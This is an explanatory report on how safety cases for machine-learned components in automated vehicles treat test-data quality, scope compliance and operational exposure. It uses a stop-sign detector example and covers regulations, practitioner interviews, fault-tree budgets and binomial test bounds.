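# Qualitative and quantitative treatment of data quality, scope compliance and operational exposure in safety cases for machine learning

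## Safety cases, machine-learned components and the two ways a number can enter

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Many authors use the wider term "assurance case", because the same form of argument is also used for security or fairness. European safety engineers have relied on safety cases for decades, and British regulation makes them mandatory for nuclear energy, as Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) report in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and a safety-case approach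 is central to them. Under these rules, a manufacturer must show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver.

Such a vehicle depends on machine-learned components. Each consists of a part whose behaviour comes from data and any checks that engineers have added around it. The safety case usually gives the component's failure rate in testing. How far that rate can be trusted depends on the quality of the test data, the chance that someone uses the component outside the conditions it was built for, and how often it meets each kind of situation. Safety cases mostly deal with these matters in words, if at all. To include them in the calculation, an engineer first has to know what kind of number each would be.

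### A safety case in four lines

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work with a deliberately simple example. A car must stop at every intersection that has a stop sign. A camera takes an image, and a component decides from the image whether it shows a stop sign. Cut down to its parts, a safety case for that component might read:

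- Claim: on public streets in Germany, the component misses the sign and gives no warning in at most 1 of 500 images that show a stop sign.
- Argument: testers ran the component on a random sample of such images, and a failure rate measured on a random sample holds, within a margin they can calculate, for the streets the sample came from.
- Evidence: the test report, with the number of images and the number of signs missed.
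- Assumption: the images are a fair sample of German streets, their labels are right, and the car stays in Germany.

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a record that someone else can inspect, and the argument is the reason that record supports the claim. An assumption is a condition that the argument needs and that engineers take as given for now. Real cases are much larger and are shaped like trees. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers break the top claim into subclaims, and those into further subclaims, until each is narrow enough to support with evidence.

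The claim covers only safety-related failures, meaning wrong outputs that can contribute to harm. Detecting a stop sign where there is none is also an error, but it makes the car stop unnecessarily, and any danger from that would need a separate claim. Dong and colleagues make the same distinction for traffic lights, treating a red light misread as green as a safety issue and the other errors as performance issues. The claim includes the words "gives no warning" because a runtime monitor, a check that runs while the car is driving, may flag a doubtful output. The car can then slow down or hand over to the driver, so a flagged miss does not count against the component. The figure of 1 in 500 is only an illustration.

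The claim and the evidence in this case contain numbers. The assumption line has none, although the argument depends heavily on it. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give such conditions their own place in the tree as "sideclaims", which need support like any other claim, because most of the remaining doubt often lies in them.

### A component without a full specification

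Engineers can write down what ordinary software should do and check the code against it, but nobody can do this for a task such as recognising a stop sign. As Kläs (2018) points out in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, developers can specify the expected behaviour of a learned component only in part, because an algorithm generalises that behaviour from a sample of data. Inspecting the finished model does not help much either, since its internal structure rarely follows human intuition.

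*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. The gap arises partly because streets and the system itself are complex, and partly because the system takes over decisions that people used to make using their understanding of the context. A computer receives an image as a grid of pixel values, and no single value identifies a pedestrian. Developers fill the gap with examples, which makes the choice of dataset an implicit specification. If the dataset has no image of a stop sign half covered in snow, for example, the developers have not specified how the component should handle one.

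The remaining option is to test on samples, which gives a probability. Safety engineers have had good reason to distrust probabilities for software. A relay wears out and fails at random, whereas a program in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. Its faults are systematic, and Kläs and colleagues note that existing safety standards therefore set no probability targets for software. But nobody knows which image the camera will take next, so whether that image will trigger a fault is a matter of probability, even though the component's response to it is fixed. Kläs and colleagues think this reasoning suits learned components especially well, because some faults will almost certainly remain and good techniques exist for estimating how often inputs trigger them.

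Dong and colleagues put the idea in exact form. Let Op(x) be the probability that x is the next input. This distribution over inputs is the operational profile. Let I(x) be 1 if the component gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The probability of a wrong output on a random input is then

λ = Σ I(x) · Op(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs (for continuous inputs it becomes an integral). I(x) depends on the component and Op(x) on the world around it. The same component, without a single change, can therefore have one failure probability in Hamburg and another in an Alpine village. A test estimates λ by drawing inputs that are meant to follow Op(x) and counting the errors. For something as open as urban traffic nobody can characterise the input distribution perfectly, and so, as *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* stresses, any measured failure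 rate only approximates the rate in use.

### Model fit, data quality, scope compliance and exposure

Kläs uses a division he proposed with Vollmer in 2018, which separates uncertainty into three sources arranged like the layers of an onion. The core is model fit, the error that remains because the model only approximates the true relation between images and signs. The next layer is data quality, the additional uncertainty from inputs in poor condition, such as images with low resolution or bad light. The outer layer is scope compliance, the likelihood that the model is operating within its intended scope, meaning the conditions for which its developers built and tested it. A component tested on German signs is out of scope on American roads. It can also fall out of scope in Germany when the signs change. Kläs counts more than 40 signs that were new, altered or obsolete there in 2017 alone.

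"Data quality" has since changed meaning. In the 2018 division it concerns the images the camera delivers in use. In the stop-sign paper, Kläs and colleagues apply it to the test data, which must be correctly labelled, representative of the intended scope, and not used by the developers to build the model. The later meaning is more useful for a safety case, because the main evidence in a safety case is a test result. Blurred images in use do not undermine that result as long as the test set contains blurred images in the right proportion, which representativeness requires. Kläs discussed unrepresentative samples under scope compliance in 2018, but the later paper puts them under data quality. The workable boundary seems to be that data quality is about the images in the test set and scope compliance is about where and when people use the component.

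Neither the onion nor the four-line case covers a fourth matter, operational exposure. This is how often, in real use, the component meets each kind of situation in which a failure could cause harm. It is easily confused with scope compliance because both depend on the operational profile. Scope compliance is the total share of Op(x) that falls on inputs inside the intended scope. Exposure describes how that share is distributed over situations within the scope, and how many such encounters occur per hour or year.

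Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, treat scope compliance and operational exposure separately. They divide the intended scope into situations by conditions such as weather and lighting, estimate a failure probability for each, and weight it by how often the situation occurs. Suppose the stop-sign component misses 1 sign in 1,000 in dry weather and 6 in 1,000 in rain. If a tenth of all encounters happen in rain, the overall failure probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.006 = 0.0015, which satisfies a claim of better than 1 in 500. In a region where four encounters in ten happen in rain, the probability is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.006 = 0.003, so the claim is false there, even though scope compliance is perfect in both regions.

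The claim of 1 in 500 is a rate per image with a stop sign, so the number of misses also depends on how many such images there are. If each sign counts as one image, a delivery van that passes ten stop signs a day would miss one about every 50 days. A car with the same component and test report that passes one a week would take nearly ten years to miss one.

### Words, classes and probabilities

An engineer can treat any of these factors qualitatively, semi-quantitatively or quantitatively. The correctness of the labels shows the difference well.

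Qualitative treatment means supporting a claim with reasons and documents. In an example with traffic-sign images, Jöckel and colleagues use "confident learning", a technique for finding labels that are probably wrong. People then check those labels and correct them where necessary, and the notebook that records the work becomes the evidence. This evidence supports an ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") claim, which means that engineers reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. An assessor cannot learn from the claim how many wrong labels are left. Jöckel and colleagues estimate the remaining faults in a separate stage of work on the data, so that testers can take them into account in the result.

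In semi-quantitative treatment an assessor puts the labels in a class or gives them a score, perhaps 4 out of 5. NIST, the US standards institute, defines this kind of assessment by the use of bins, scales or representative numbers whose values and meanings do not carry over to other contexts. A 4 on one company's scale need not match a 4 on another's, and labels that score 4 are not twice as good as labels that score 2. (NIST counts bare verbal levels such as "low" and "high" as qualitative, but arithmetic is no more possible with those.)

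Quantitative treatment gives a probability or a rate with a bound, such as at most 1 wrong label in 1,000. In NIST's definition, the numbers keep their meaning and proportions both inside and outside the assessment, so 2 in 1,000 is twice as many as 1 in 1,000, whoever does the counting. An engineer may add such figures to other probabilities or multiply them together.

### A number inside the claim and a number about the claim

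Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways of bringing probability into a safety case. In internal assessment, the probability is part of the claim itself, as in "the component fails at most once in 500 uses", and some nuclear systems have claims of this kind. The evidence and subclaims then contain probabilities too, and specific theories, such as the statistics of sampling, determine how these propagate up to the main claim. In external assessment, the claim has no number in it ("the system is correct"), and the assessors state how strongly they believe it. Bloomfield and Rushby say plainly that this figure is a subjective judgement and not a measured frequency, however carefully a group of assessors arrives at it. Here, "model term" means a factor that enters the failure calculation as its own probability or rate, and "confidence score" means a number that expresses belief in a claim.

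The same statement about labels, for example that at most 1 in 1,000 is wrong, can enter a safety case in both ways. When the number is used as a model term, Kläs and colleagues add this 0.001 to the failure probability found in testing, on the cautious assumption that every wrong label could hide a missed stop sign. If the overall limit is 0.002, label errors take up half of it, which leaves 0.001 for the failure probability found in testing.

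Suppose instead that the assessors write, "we are 95% sure that the labels are adequate". This figure can't be used in the failure calculation, because the remaining 5% is doubt about the statement, not the share of labels that are wrong. If the statement is false, the true share might be 2 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, and the score would be 95% in either case. Entering 0.05 anyway would give a result 25 times the limit. Leaving it out avoids this error, but then the doubt about the labels doesn't affect the failure probability at all. Assessors can combine the score with scores for other claims to estimate how far they should believe the top claim. Methods exist for this, but it is a separate calculation from the failure probability.

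A safety case can also use both kinds of number together. In "We are 95% sure that at most 1 label in 1,000 is wrong", the 1 in 1,000 is a model term inside the claim and the 95% is a confidence score about the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this combination plausible, with the internal number used for chance in the world, such as how many sensors fail on a mission, and the external number for gaps in the assessors' knowledge.

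The confidence level is another percentage, and people easily mistake it for a confidence score. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues ask for a bound on the failure probability at a confidence level of 99.99%. This level is the share of repeated tests in which a bound computed the same way would hold. It accounts for chance in which test images are drawn, assuming that the sample is random and the labels are correct. It does not measure whether those assumptions are true, so the report would still show 99.99% if a tenth of the labels were wrong.

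## Why these factors are usually left in words

In 2022, Kläs and colleagues reviewed about a dozen published proposals for safety cases with machine-learned components to see which kinds of evidence were expressed as numbers. Test results usually were. Checks during operation were mostly just recommended, and data quality was treated as a condition to satisfy or a shortcoming to document. They knew of no proposal that estimated a dataset's shortcomings and included them in the component's failure rate.

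There are several explanations for this habit. Most of them are good explanations for one of the factors and poor ones for the rest.

### What the published structures ask for

Of the proposals, the nn-dependability-kit, a 2019 toolkit by Cheng and colleagues, came closest to a full calculation. Its top claim contains a number, and its runtime monitor checks whether the training data support the network's current decision. Kläs and colleagues found that it lacks an explanation of why all the pieces together establish the number, and mathematics for combining a test result from before release with a monitor that works afterwards.

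Data quality is handled less well. Wozniak and colleagues' 2020 pattern has goals for proper labelling, coverage of the domain, the amount of data and the separation of test data from training data. AMLAS, the 2021 guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, sets requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. For the stop-sign component, relevance would mean roughly that the images come from German streets and from a camera like the car's. Completeness would mean that the images include rain, night and snow. Accuracy would mean that the labels are right, and balance would mean that no important condition is too rare.

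Where the data fall short of the requirements, AMLAS has developers justify and document the discrepancy. Suppose developers estimate from a check that about 100 of 100,000 test images have the wrong label, but they can't tell which ones. They can record this and explain that relabelling everything would cost too much. The record is useful to the assessor, but it doesn't change the failure rate stated at the top of the safety case.

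The review is the related-work section of a paper written to fill the gap it describes, and it isn't exhaustive. It omits Dong and colleagues, who had already included the operational profile in the failure probability in 2021. It covers scope compliance only briefly and operational exposure not at all. It is also four years old, so it predates the European aviation regulator's proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, and the publication in December 2024 of ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, which was only a proposal at the time. By 2026 at least one method, that of Herd, Kelly and Trapp, includes exposure as a model term. The finding is best read as describing common practice around 2022, with exceptions before and since.

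### The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles

The UN rules on automated driving are a more recent test, and they matter more because manufacturers will have to follow them. The vote of 24 June 2026 covered a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it counts as adopted six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

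When the drafts came before the forum in March, the Japanese co-chair of the working group explained that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The session report is in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the accompanying guidance. Under the proposal, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the acceptance criterion for the vehicle as a whole, which is the comparison with a "competent and careful" human driver. They could choose one approach or combine several, and the guidance would not presume any of them to be better. One manufacturer could presumably argue from collision rates and another from a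 list of driving behaviours. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the May 2026 draft of the guidance introduces no new obligations, so it would not require a particular approach.

The regulation is more demanding about scope. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, a company that sells software for measuring test coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs. In the safety case, the manufacturer must explain how it selected test scenarios to give reasonable coverage of the intended scope and its boundaries, and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind that judgement. Foretellix has an obvious interest in making the requirement sound large, but the quoted wording does require numbers.

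These numbers, however, are not the kind a failure calculation needs. Coverage measures how much of the intended scope the tests reached. A test programme that includes snow has covered snow, whether the cars will meet it on two days a year or sixty. Coverage also doesn't give the chance that a car ends up outside the scope. An engineer who reads "95% coverage" in a safety case therefore can't use it as a factor in the stop-sign calculation.

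The manufacturer also chooses the metric and the target. Foretellix interprets reasonable coverage as a pass/fail criterion, and an assessor may reject a safety case that lacks it, but someone still has to decide what is reasonable. The European Commission proposed guidance on this in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), assessors could consider the operational environment, the required driving skills, scenario types and compliance with the rules of the road, but none of these alone can robustly document coverage.

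National and European rules take a similar approach. The British Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires a driverless vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and lists a review of the safety case as the method of assessment. An EU regulation on the approval of fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, sets performance requirements and tests. Its preamble adds that these alone are not enough for such complex systems, so manufacturers must also supply documentation showing that there is no unreasonable risk. Some laws set a numerical target for the vehicle as a whole, but such a target does not determine how the safety case treats its test data.

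So a manufacturer can satisfy rules of this kind with good documents, but this explains only a small part of the preference for words, which must have other causes. None of the provisions quoted here prevents a manufacturer from giving label errors or scope compliance as a probability, and a safety case that did so would presumably make the assessor's review easier.

### A tradition built around systematic faults

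Safety engineers left software out of failure calculations long before cars used neural networks. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions in electrical and electronic systems, does quantify failure. It uses a failure rate for functions that work continuously, such as collision avoidance, and a probability of failure on demand for functions that act only when called on, such as a manual safety shutdown. Engineers can then derive a target for each part of the system, for example with a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole.

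In practice, as Kläs and colleagues explain, these targets only address random faults. Engineers try to avoid systematic software faults, remove the ones they find and build the system to tolerate the rest, but they don't quantify these faults. The faults that remain still contribute to the function's real failure rate, even though the calculation leaves them out.

Someone with this training would likely follow a careful procedure for collecting and labelling the images in a test dataset, document it, and claim that the remaining errors are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This kind of argument is useful when a numerical target is lenient. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning system for a risk so small that people had always accepted it without any warning. Even a warning that often fails to appear is better than none, so the target would be lenient, and a component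 could meet it while still containing faults that its developers could easily remove. Under an ALARP argument, they would still have to remove those faults. Kläs and colleagues therefore want a safety case to have two branches, one for the numerical target and one for ALARP.

When the ALARP branch is the only argument covering data quality, it rests on the unstated assumption that doing everything practicable makes the remaining data errors too small to matter for the target. Kläs and colleagues think this is usually false. Their experience from data science projects and their discussions with practitioners suggest that data of that quality would cost far more than anyone could call reasonably practicable. They give no figures, so this is an informed opinion. The stop-sign example supports it, though, because a label error rate of only 1 in 1,000 already took up half the limit.

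The tradition explains where the habit of leaving these factors in words came from, but it doesn't seem to justify it. A safety case that reports a failure rate from testing already treats probabilities as meaningful for this component, so the argument from systematic faults can't be the reason for stopping there. The other factors also aren't software faults. A wrong label is an entry in a dataset, a border crossing is an event in traffic, and rain is weather. People can count all three without taking any view on how software fails.

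### Conditions that nobody has sampled

Scope compliance is technically difficult to quantify. If a component is intended for German streets, testers can sample images from those streets, but there are infinitely many possible inputs outside that scope and no list to sample from. The component's failure rate on those inputs therefore can't be measured.

Runtime monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs have the same problem. Their developers have plenty of examples from inside the scope but no representative set from outside it. They can measure how often a monitor raises a false alarm on ordinary German images, and they can compare two monitors on a chosen collection of strange images. But no test gives them the figure they need, which is the share of all out-of-scope inputs that the monitor catches. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such monitors as a last line of defence, but consider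 it questionable to include them in the calculation. Because Kläs and colleagues want more numbers in safety cases, this is probably the best-founded case for leaving something in words.

However, this obstacle concerns only what happens outside the scope. Records of past journeys are direct evidence of how often the car leaves it. Engineers can also estimate the effect of a simple GPS check, because the location of the German border is known. Kläs and colleagues concede that statistics alone will rarely give the probability of leaving the scope, so experts have to supply part of the estimate. Whether the resulting number is better than a verbal argument, which also involves judgement, depends on how pessimistic the experts are willing to be.

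The obstacle mostly disappears for operational exposure. Ordinary cars already encounter the same stop signs in the same rain, so a developer can count these encounters without a driverless fleet. Exposure would be harder to estimate for a component meant for a new kind of vehicle in a new kind of place, since past records may not resemble its use.

Some aspects of data quality are easier to quantify than others. The developer has all the labels and can check a random sample. Representativeness is harder to measure because it depends on streets that are not in the dataset. Kläs and colleagues, who criticize qualitative treatment, worked out the calculation only for label errors and left biased and incomplete datasets to later work. They therefore still had no number for two of their three conditions on test data, that it be unseen and representative.

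### Who holds the data and who writes the case

A more mundane explanation is that the relevant knowledge is split between two professions. Data scientists usually answer for the quality of the machine-learned component, according to Jöckel and colleagues, but few of them know the tools for writing safety cases. Those tools are mainly for safety engineers who work on the whole system. A data scientist who knows how many labels looked doubtful may therefore never read the safety case's argument that the labels are adequate.

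Jöckel and colleagues built a framework, pyAC, to bridge this gap. It lets data scientists work on their part of the safety case in Jupyter Notebook, a program they already use, which combines text, code and its output in one document. They can break claims down and produce the evidence there, then pass the result to whatever tool the safety engineers use. The notebook also records which versions of the model and data the evidence belongs to, so an outside assessor can follow and repeat the work.

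Even in pyAC, much of what the data scientist passes to the safety engineer is text. Each claim has its context and assumptions attached as text, and the data scientist adds a written conclusion about how the evidence supports it. That conclusion could include a label error rate. But if it says only "we found the suspicious labels and corrected them where necessary", the safety engineer has no number to include in a failure probability, even if the rate appears a few lines earlier in the notebook.

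It is hard to tell how much of the habit this division of labour explains. Jöckel and colleagues take it as the premise of their pyAC paper and didn't survey anyone to establish it. The explanation sounds right for data quality. It is weaker for scope compliance and exposure, because the useful records may belong to a fleet operator or a road authority rather than to either profession.

### Agreeing on a wording

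A standard expressed in words can also win political support before people agree on what it means, as happened in the British debate about driverless cars. The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on three possible safety standards: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but beyond that they were divided. When the government later proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, and many asked what the phrase meant. *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026), a Department for Transport consultation paper, recounts this history and proposes the same standard again.

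The department also commissioned six public workshops. Participants moderately supported the phrase but often found it ambiguous. They explained it by describing how such a person drives and hardly mentioned statistics. A phrase like this probably gets broad support because someone who imagines a driving examiner and someone who imagines a sensible neighbour can both agree to it. If it were replaced with a figure, they would notice that they disagree.

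Two people in these exercises did suggest a figure, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport rejected the idea for several reasons. Driverless fleets in Britain will be too small and too local to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A fair benchmark is hard to find, because safety varies between types of road and some police forces' collision records have been unreliable. Collisions also become known only after a vehicle is on the road, which is too late to inform the decision to allow it there.

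These objections are serious for a collision target, because collisions are rare, but they are much weaker for numerical targets on the factors in this report. Anyone who rechecks 10,000 labels will find about ten errors if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and can do so before the car has driven anywhere. Even so, the department's draft leaves scope compliance in words. Its ninth principle is that vehicles should drive themselves only within the limits for which they were designed, and should have a strategy for situations where they might exceed those limits. The draft gives no figure for how often a vehicle may get into such a situation.

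Developers also have reason to prefer words because a qualitative claim is harder to refute, and so safer to sign. If a developer writes that at most 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, and an assessor rechecks 10,000 labels and finds 40 errors, the claim becomes hard to defend. The same finding would not contradict the statement that "trained staff checked the labels with care". This difference gives the assessor an equally good reason to ask for the number.

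### What practitioners think of numbers

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, asked people who write and review safety cases how they decide whether to believe one. They invited 29 people from their own professional networks and interviewed 19, who had an average of 16 years of experience in assurance. All 19 had worked on safety cases or similar assurance cases for real systems. Nine had worked on such cases in the car industry, six in defence, and smaller numbers in rail, aviation, nuclear energy and other fields. Two analysts separately labelled each passage of every transcript by topic. They agreed on 57% of the detailed labels at first and on 97% after discussing them.

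All 19 participants relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had used "defeaters", written objections that someone deliberately raises against a safety case and its authors must answer. Nine used checklists. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, one had a positive opinion, and the others had no opinion or gave no clear answer.

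Of the 13, eleven knew of quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system, although some had tried small examples. One first heard of them in the interview, and the analysts couldn't establish any experience for the other. Of the two interviewees who had used a quantitative method on a real system, one liked it and the other's view was unclear. The negative verdict therefore comes almost entirely from people who hadn't used these methods on a real system. They may be right, since experienced engineers often have good reasons for not trying something, but the interviews don't show that quantitative methods failed in use. Diemert and colleagues also point out that a small sample from their own contacts can't support statistical conclusions about the profession.

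The more important limit is that the quantitative methods discussed in these interviews produce confidence scores for the top claim. Nobody asked the participants whether a safety case should state the share of wrong labels or the chance of leaving the intended scope. The interviews are therefore only indirect evidence about model terms, and one has to check each objection separately to see whether it applies to them.

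Ten participants thought the result would be hard to interpret. If the method gives 0.82, it is unclear whether that is high, or whether 0.87 would be enough to put the system on the road. Scores have this problem because they have no natural threshold. A failure probability that includes label errors can be compared with the quantitative target, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to it. One participant similarly imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident that the system would not harm anyone, and then having to prove the 86%. A developer with a label error rate could reasonably answer by pointing to the batch of labels that someone rechecked.

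Nine participants worried about subjectivity, since two assessors may enter quite different numbers and nobody can say whom to trust. How serious this problem is depends on the factor. Two people who count wrong labels in the same batch should get similar counts, except where people disagree about what an image shows. But expert estimates of how often drivers will take a car outside its intended scope may well differ by a factor of ten, and then the objection applies to a model term just as it does to a score.

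Thirteen participants named extra work, the most common barrier, and some said managers would be reluctant to pay for it. Twelve complained of inadequate guidance, and one of these blamed the technical standards, which require a safety case without explaining how to judge one. Both complaints were about assessing confidence by any method, including qualitative ones, so they would probably apply to measuring label errors or exposure too. They also fit the participants' reported motives, since 12 of the 19 prepared safety cases to comply with a standard, a regulation or a contract. People who write a document because a rule requires it tend to supply what the rule requires, and the UN and British rules mostly require a well-documented argument.

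Some participants went further and told Diemert and colleagues that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". They reasoned that people outside the field rightly trust numbers in other branches of engineering and will trust this one too, whereas without a number they have to look for other grounds for trust. This objection applies fully to model terms, because a figure for scope compliance that two engineers agreed on in a meeting looks the same in the calculation as one based on three years of fleet records.

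## Setting a numerical target and testing against it

A failure rate means little without a limit to compare it with. The limit in the stop-sign example, 0.002 (1 miss in 500), is only an illustration, but a manufacturer has to justify the limit it uses. To do that, it must decide how much risk the whole car may pose, then work out how much of that risk the camera may contribute.

### Where a limit comes from

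A risk acceptance criterion is a rule for deciding how much risk is tolerable. One such criterion, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), compares the deaths a new technical system might cause with the risk of dying that people already face. It allows only a very small increase in that risk, which tends to produce strict limits. According to Kläs and colleagues, the numerical targets in existing safety standards derive from MEM.

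Another criterion, which engineers often call by its French abbreviation, GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good as comparable systems already in service. It suits a new railway signalling system that replaces an old one, but it helps little when a learned component takes over a job that no machine has done before.

Positive risk balance avoids this by requiring automated vehicles to cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers do. Because drivers make many mistakes, this limit can be much more lenient than one derived from MEM. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about robotic surgery in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot would in many cases reduce the risk to patients.

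Unlike all of these, ALARP has no fixed number. What counts as reasonably practicable depends on the technology available and on what a further improvement would cost, so the same component could satisfy ALARP this year and fail it in three years.

### Why a safety case needs both a limit and ALARP

The two branches that Kläs and colleagues want in a safety case, one for the numerical target and one for ALARP, come from a proposal they made in 2021. If a sign recogniser misses 1 stop sign in 200 and its developers have made every reasonably practicable improvement, they have satisfied ALARP, but the component still fails two and a half times as often as the limit of 1 in 500 allows. Safety engineers normally apply ALARP only to risks that are already below some upper limit, because reducing a risk as far as is reasonably practicable doesn't necessarily make it low enough.

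The warning system, by contrast, has a lenient target, so only the ALARP branch gives developers a reason to remove faults that are easy to fix.

The branches also need different evidence. Finding and removing faults while building and analysing a model supports the ALARP branch, but it doesn't show how often the remaining faults will cause a miss on the road. For the numerical branch, Kläs and colleagues rely on the specification, the final test and measures taken during operation. If a developer looks through the failures in the final test and retrains the model to fix them, that work supports the ALARP branch, but the numerical branch then needs new test images because the old ones have influenced the training.

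An assessor can dispute either branch, asking why the limit is 0.002 and not 0.001, or how the developers know that another month of work would have achieved little. Having both branches at least keeps the arguments separate, so a strong answer to one question can't obscure a weak answer to the other.

### The figure in the EU regulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, contains a number that could serve as a starting point. A footnote in its Annex II gives an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, with reference to accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU.

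The current consolidated version of the regulation dates from 24 March 2026. It incorporates an amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which adds requirements for automated valet parking and revises some definitions. The amendment does not change Annex II, so the footnote still applies as the Commission wrote it in 2022.

The same footnote lets manufacturers use other metrics and methods instead of this figure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's research centre, describes the figure as only an example and adds that a manufacturer may even use a qualitative metric. It also points out that the figure, as an EU-wide average, doesn't fit any particular vehicle or place and mixes competent and careful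 drivers with everyone else. A manufacturer could respond by setting a stricter limit.

The regulation does require a comparison. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. For example, a robotaxi would be compared with taxis, and an automated shuttle with buses. This is slightly weaker than positive risk balance, since a vehicle exactly as safe as its manually driven counterpart would pass.

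Manufacturers have to make the comparison for the vehicle overall and for each safety-relevant scenario. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) quotes this requirement from Annex III in a later addendum. A car that is far safer than a human driver on motorways therefore can't use that to make up for being worse at junctions. For a component that reads stop signs, the comparison by scenario may well be the harder one.

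### From the car to the camera

Engineers can use a fault tree to relate deaths per hour to missed signs per image. The EU regulation lists fault tree analysis among the methods a manufacturer may use. Kläs and colleagues assume that the component's target comes from a fault tree analysis already carried out, but they don't show the tree. The tree below uses invented numbers, chosen so that the result is 0.002.

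The top event in the fault tree is a death caused by the car, limited to 10⁻⁷ per hour. Any one of several causes, such as failed brakes, an overlooked pedestrian or a missed stop sign, is enough to produce it, so an OR gate joins them. The rates of rare causes add up, so the limit can be divided among them. If a tenth is allotted to missed stop signs, they may cause at most 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

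A missed sign kills someone only if several things go wrong together, which is an AND gate:

- The component misses the sign and gives no warning. This is the probability p that the engineers want to find.
- The car's digital map doesn't show the sign either (1 in 100).
- Another vehicle is crossing, and neither manages to avoid the collision (1 in 100).
- The collision is fatal (1 in 20).

The probabilities at an AND gate multiply. If the car meets one stop sign per hour and each fatal collision kills one person, then

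p × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 10⁻⁸,

which gives p = 0.002. A car that meets ten signs an hour would need a limit ten times as strict, so operational exposure is already part of the target before any testing starts.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent or each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. The camera and the map might both fail on a newly installed sign of a new design, because the developers had no pictures of it and the map is older than the sign. Suppose the map lacks 1 in 10 of the signs that the camera misses, instead of 1 in 100. The stop-sign branch then causes 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and uses up the budget for the entire car, although the camera still meets its target. The 2024 guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues allows a criterion to be split this way only if the system's architecture gives reason to believe that the failures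 are to some degree independent.

### How few misses are enough

With the target fixed, testers can work out what test result would support it. In the example by Kläs and colleagues, the testers have 100,000 images of stop signs from German public streets and want a confidence level of 0.9999. They don't need images without stop signs, because the claim covers only missed signs.

A component exactly at the limit, missing 1 sign in 500, would miss 200 on average in a test of 100,000 images, but a lucky selection of images might produce 190 or 180. Testers who accepted up to 200 misses would pass this component about half the time, and would often pass slightly worse ones too. They need to set the maximum low enough that luck is not a believable explanation for a pass. At a confidence level of 0.9999, a component at the limit would pass in at most 1 of 10,000 repeated tests.

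The binomial distribution gives this count. Let n be the number of images, p the true probability of a miss and X the number of misses in the test. The probability of seeing k misses or fewer is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = k.

Here pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ is the probability of missing i particular images and getting the rest right, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick those i images out of n. Once the test has given k, testers solve for the unknown p by finding the value at which the sum equals 1 minus the confidence level, here 0.0001. That value is the upper bound on the failure probability, since a result this good would be even less likely if p were larger. The bound is one-sided because the only concern is that the component might be worse than it appeared in the test.

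The component passes if the bound is no higher than 0.002. Kläs and colleagues calculate that this requires fewer than 149 misses in the 100,000 images. (An exact calculation would narrowly allow 149 too, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.) 148 misses is a rate of about 1 in 676, so the miss rate in the test has to be about a quarter lower than the claimed rate.

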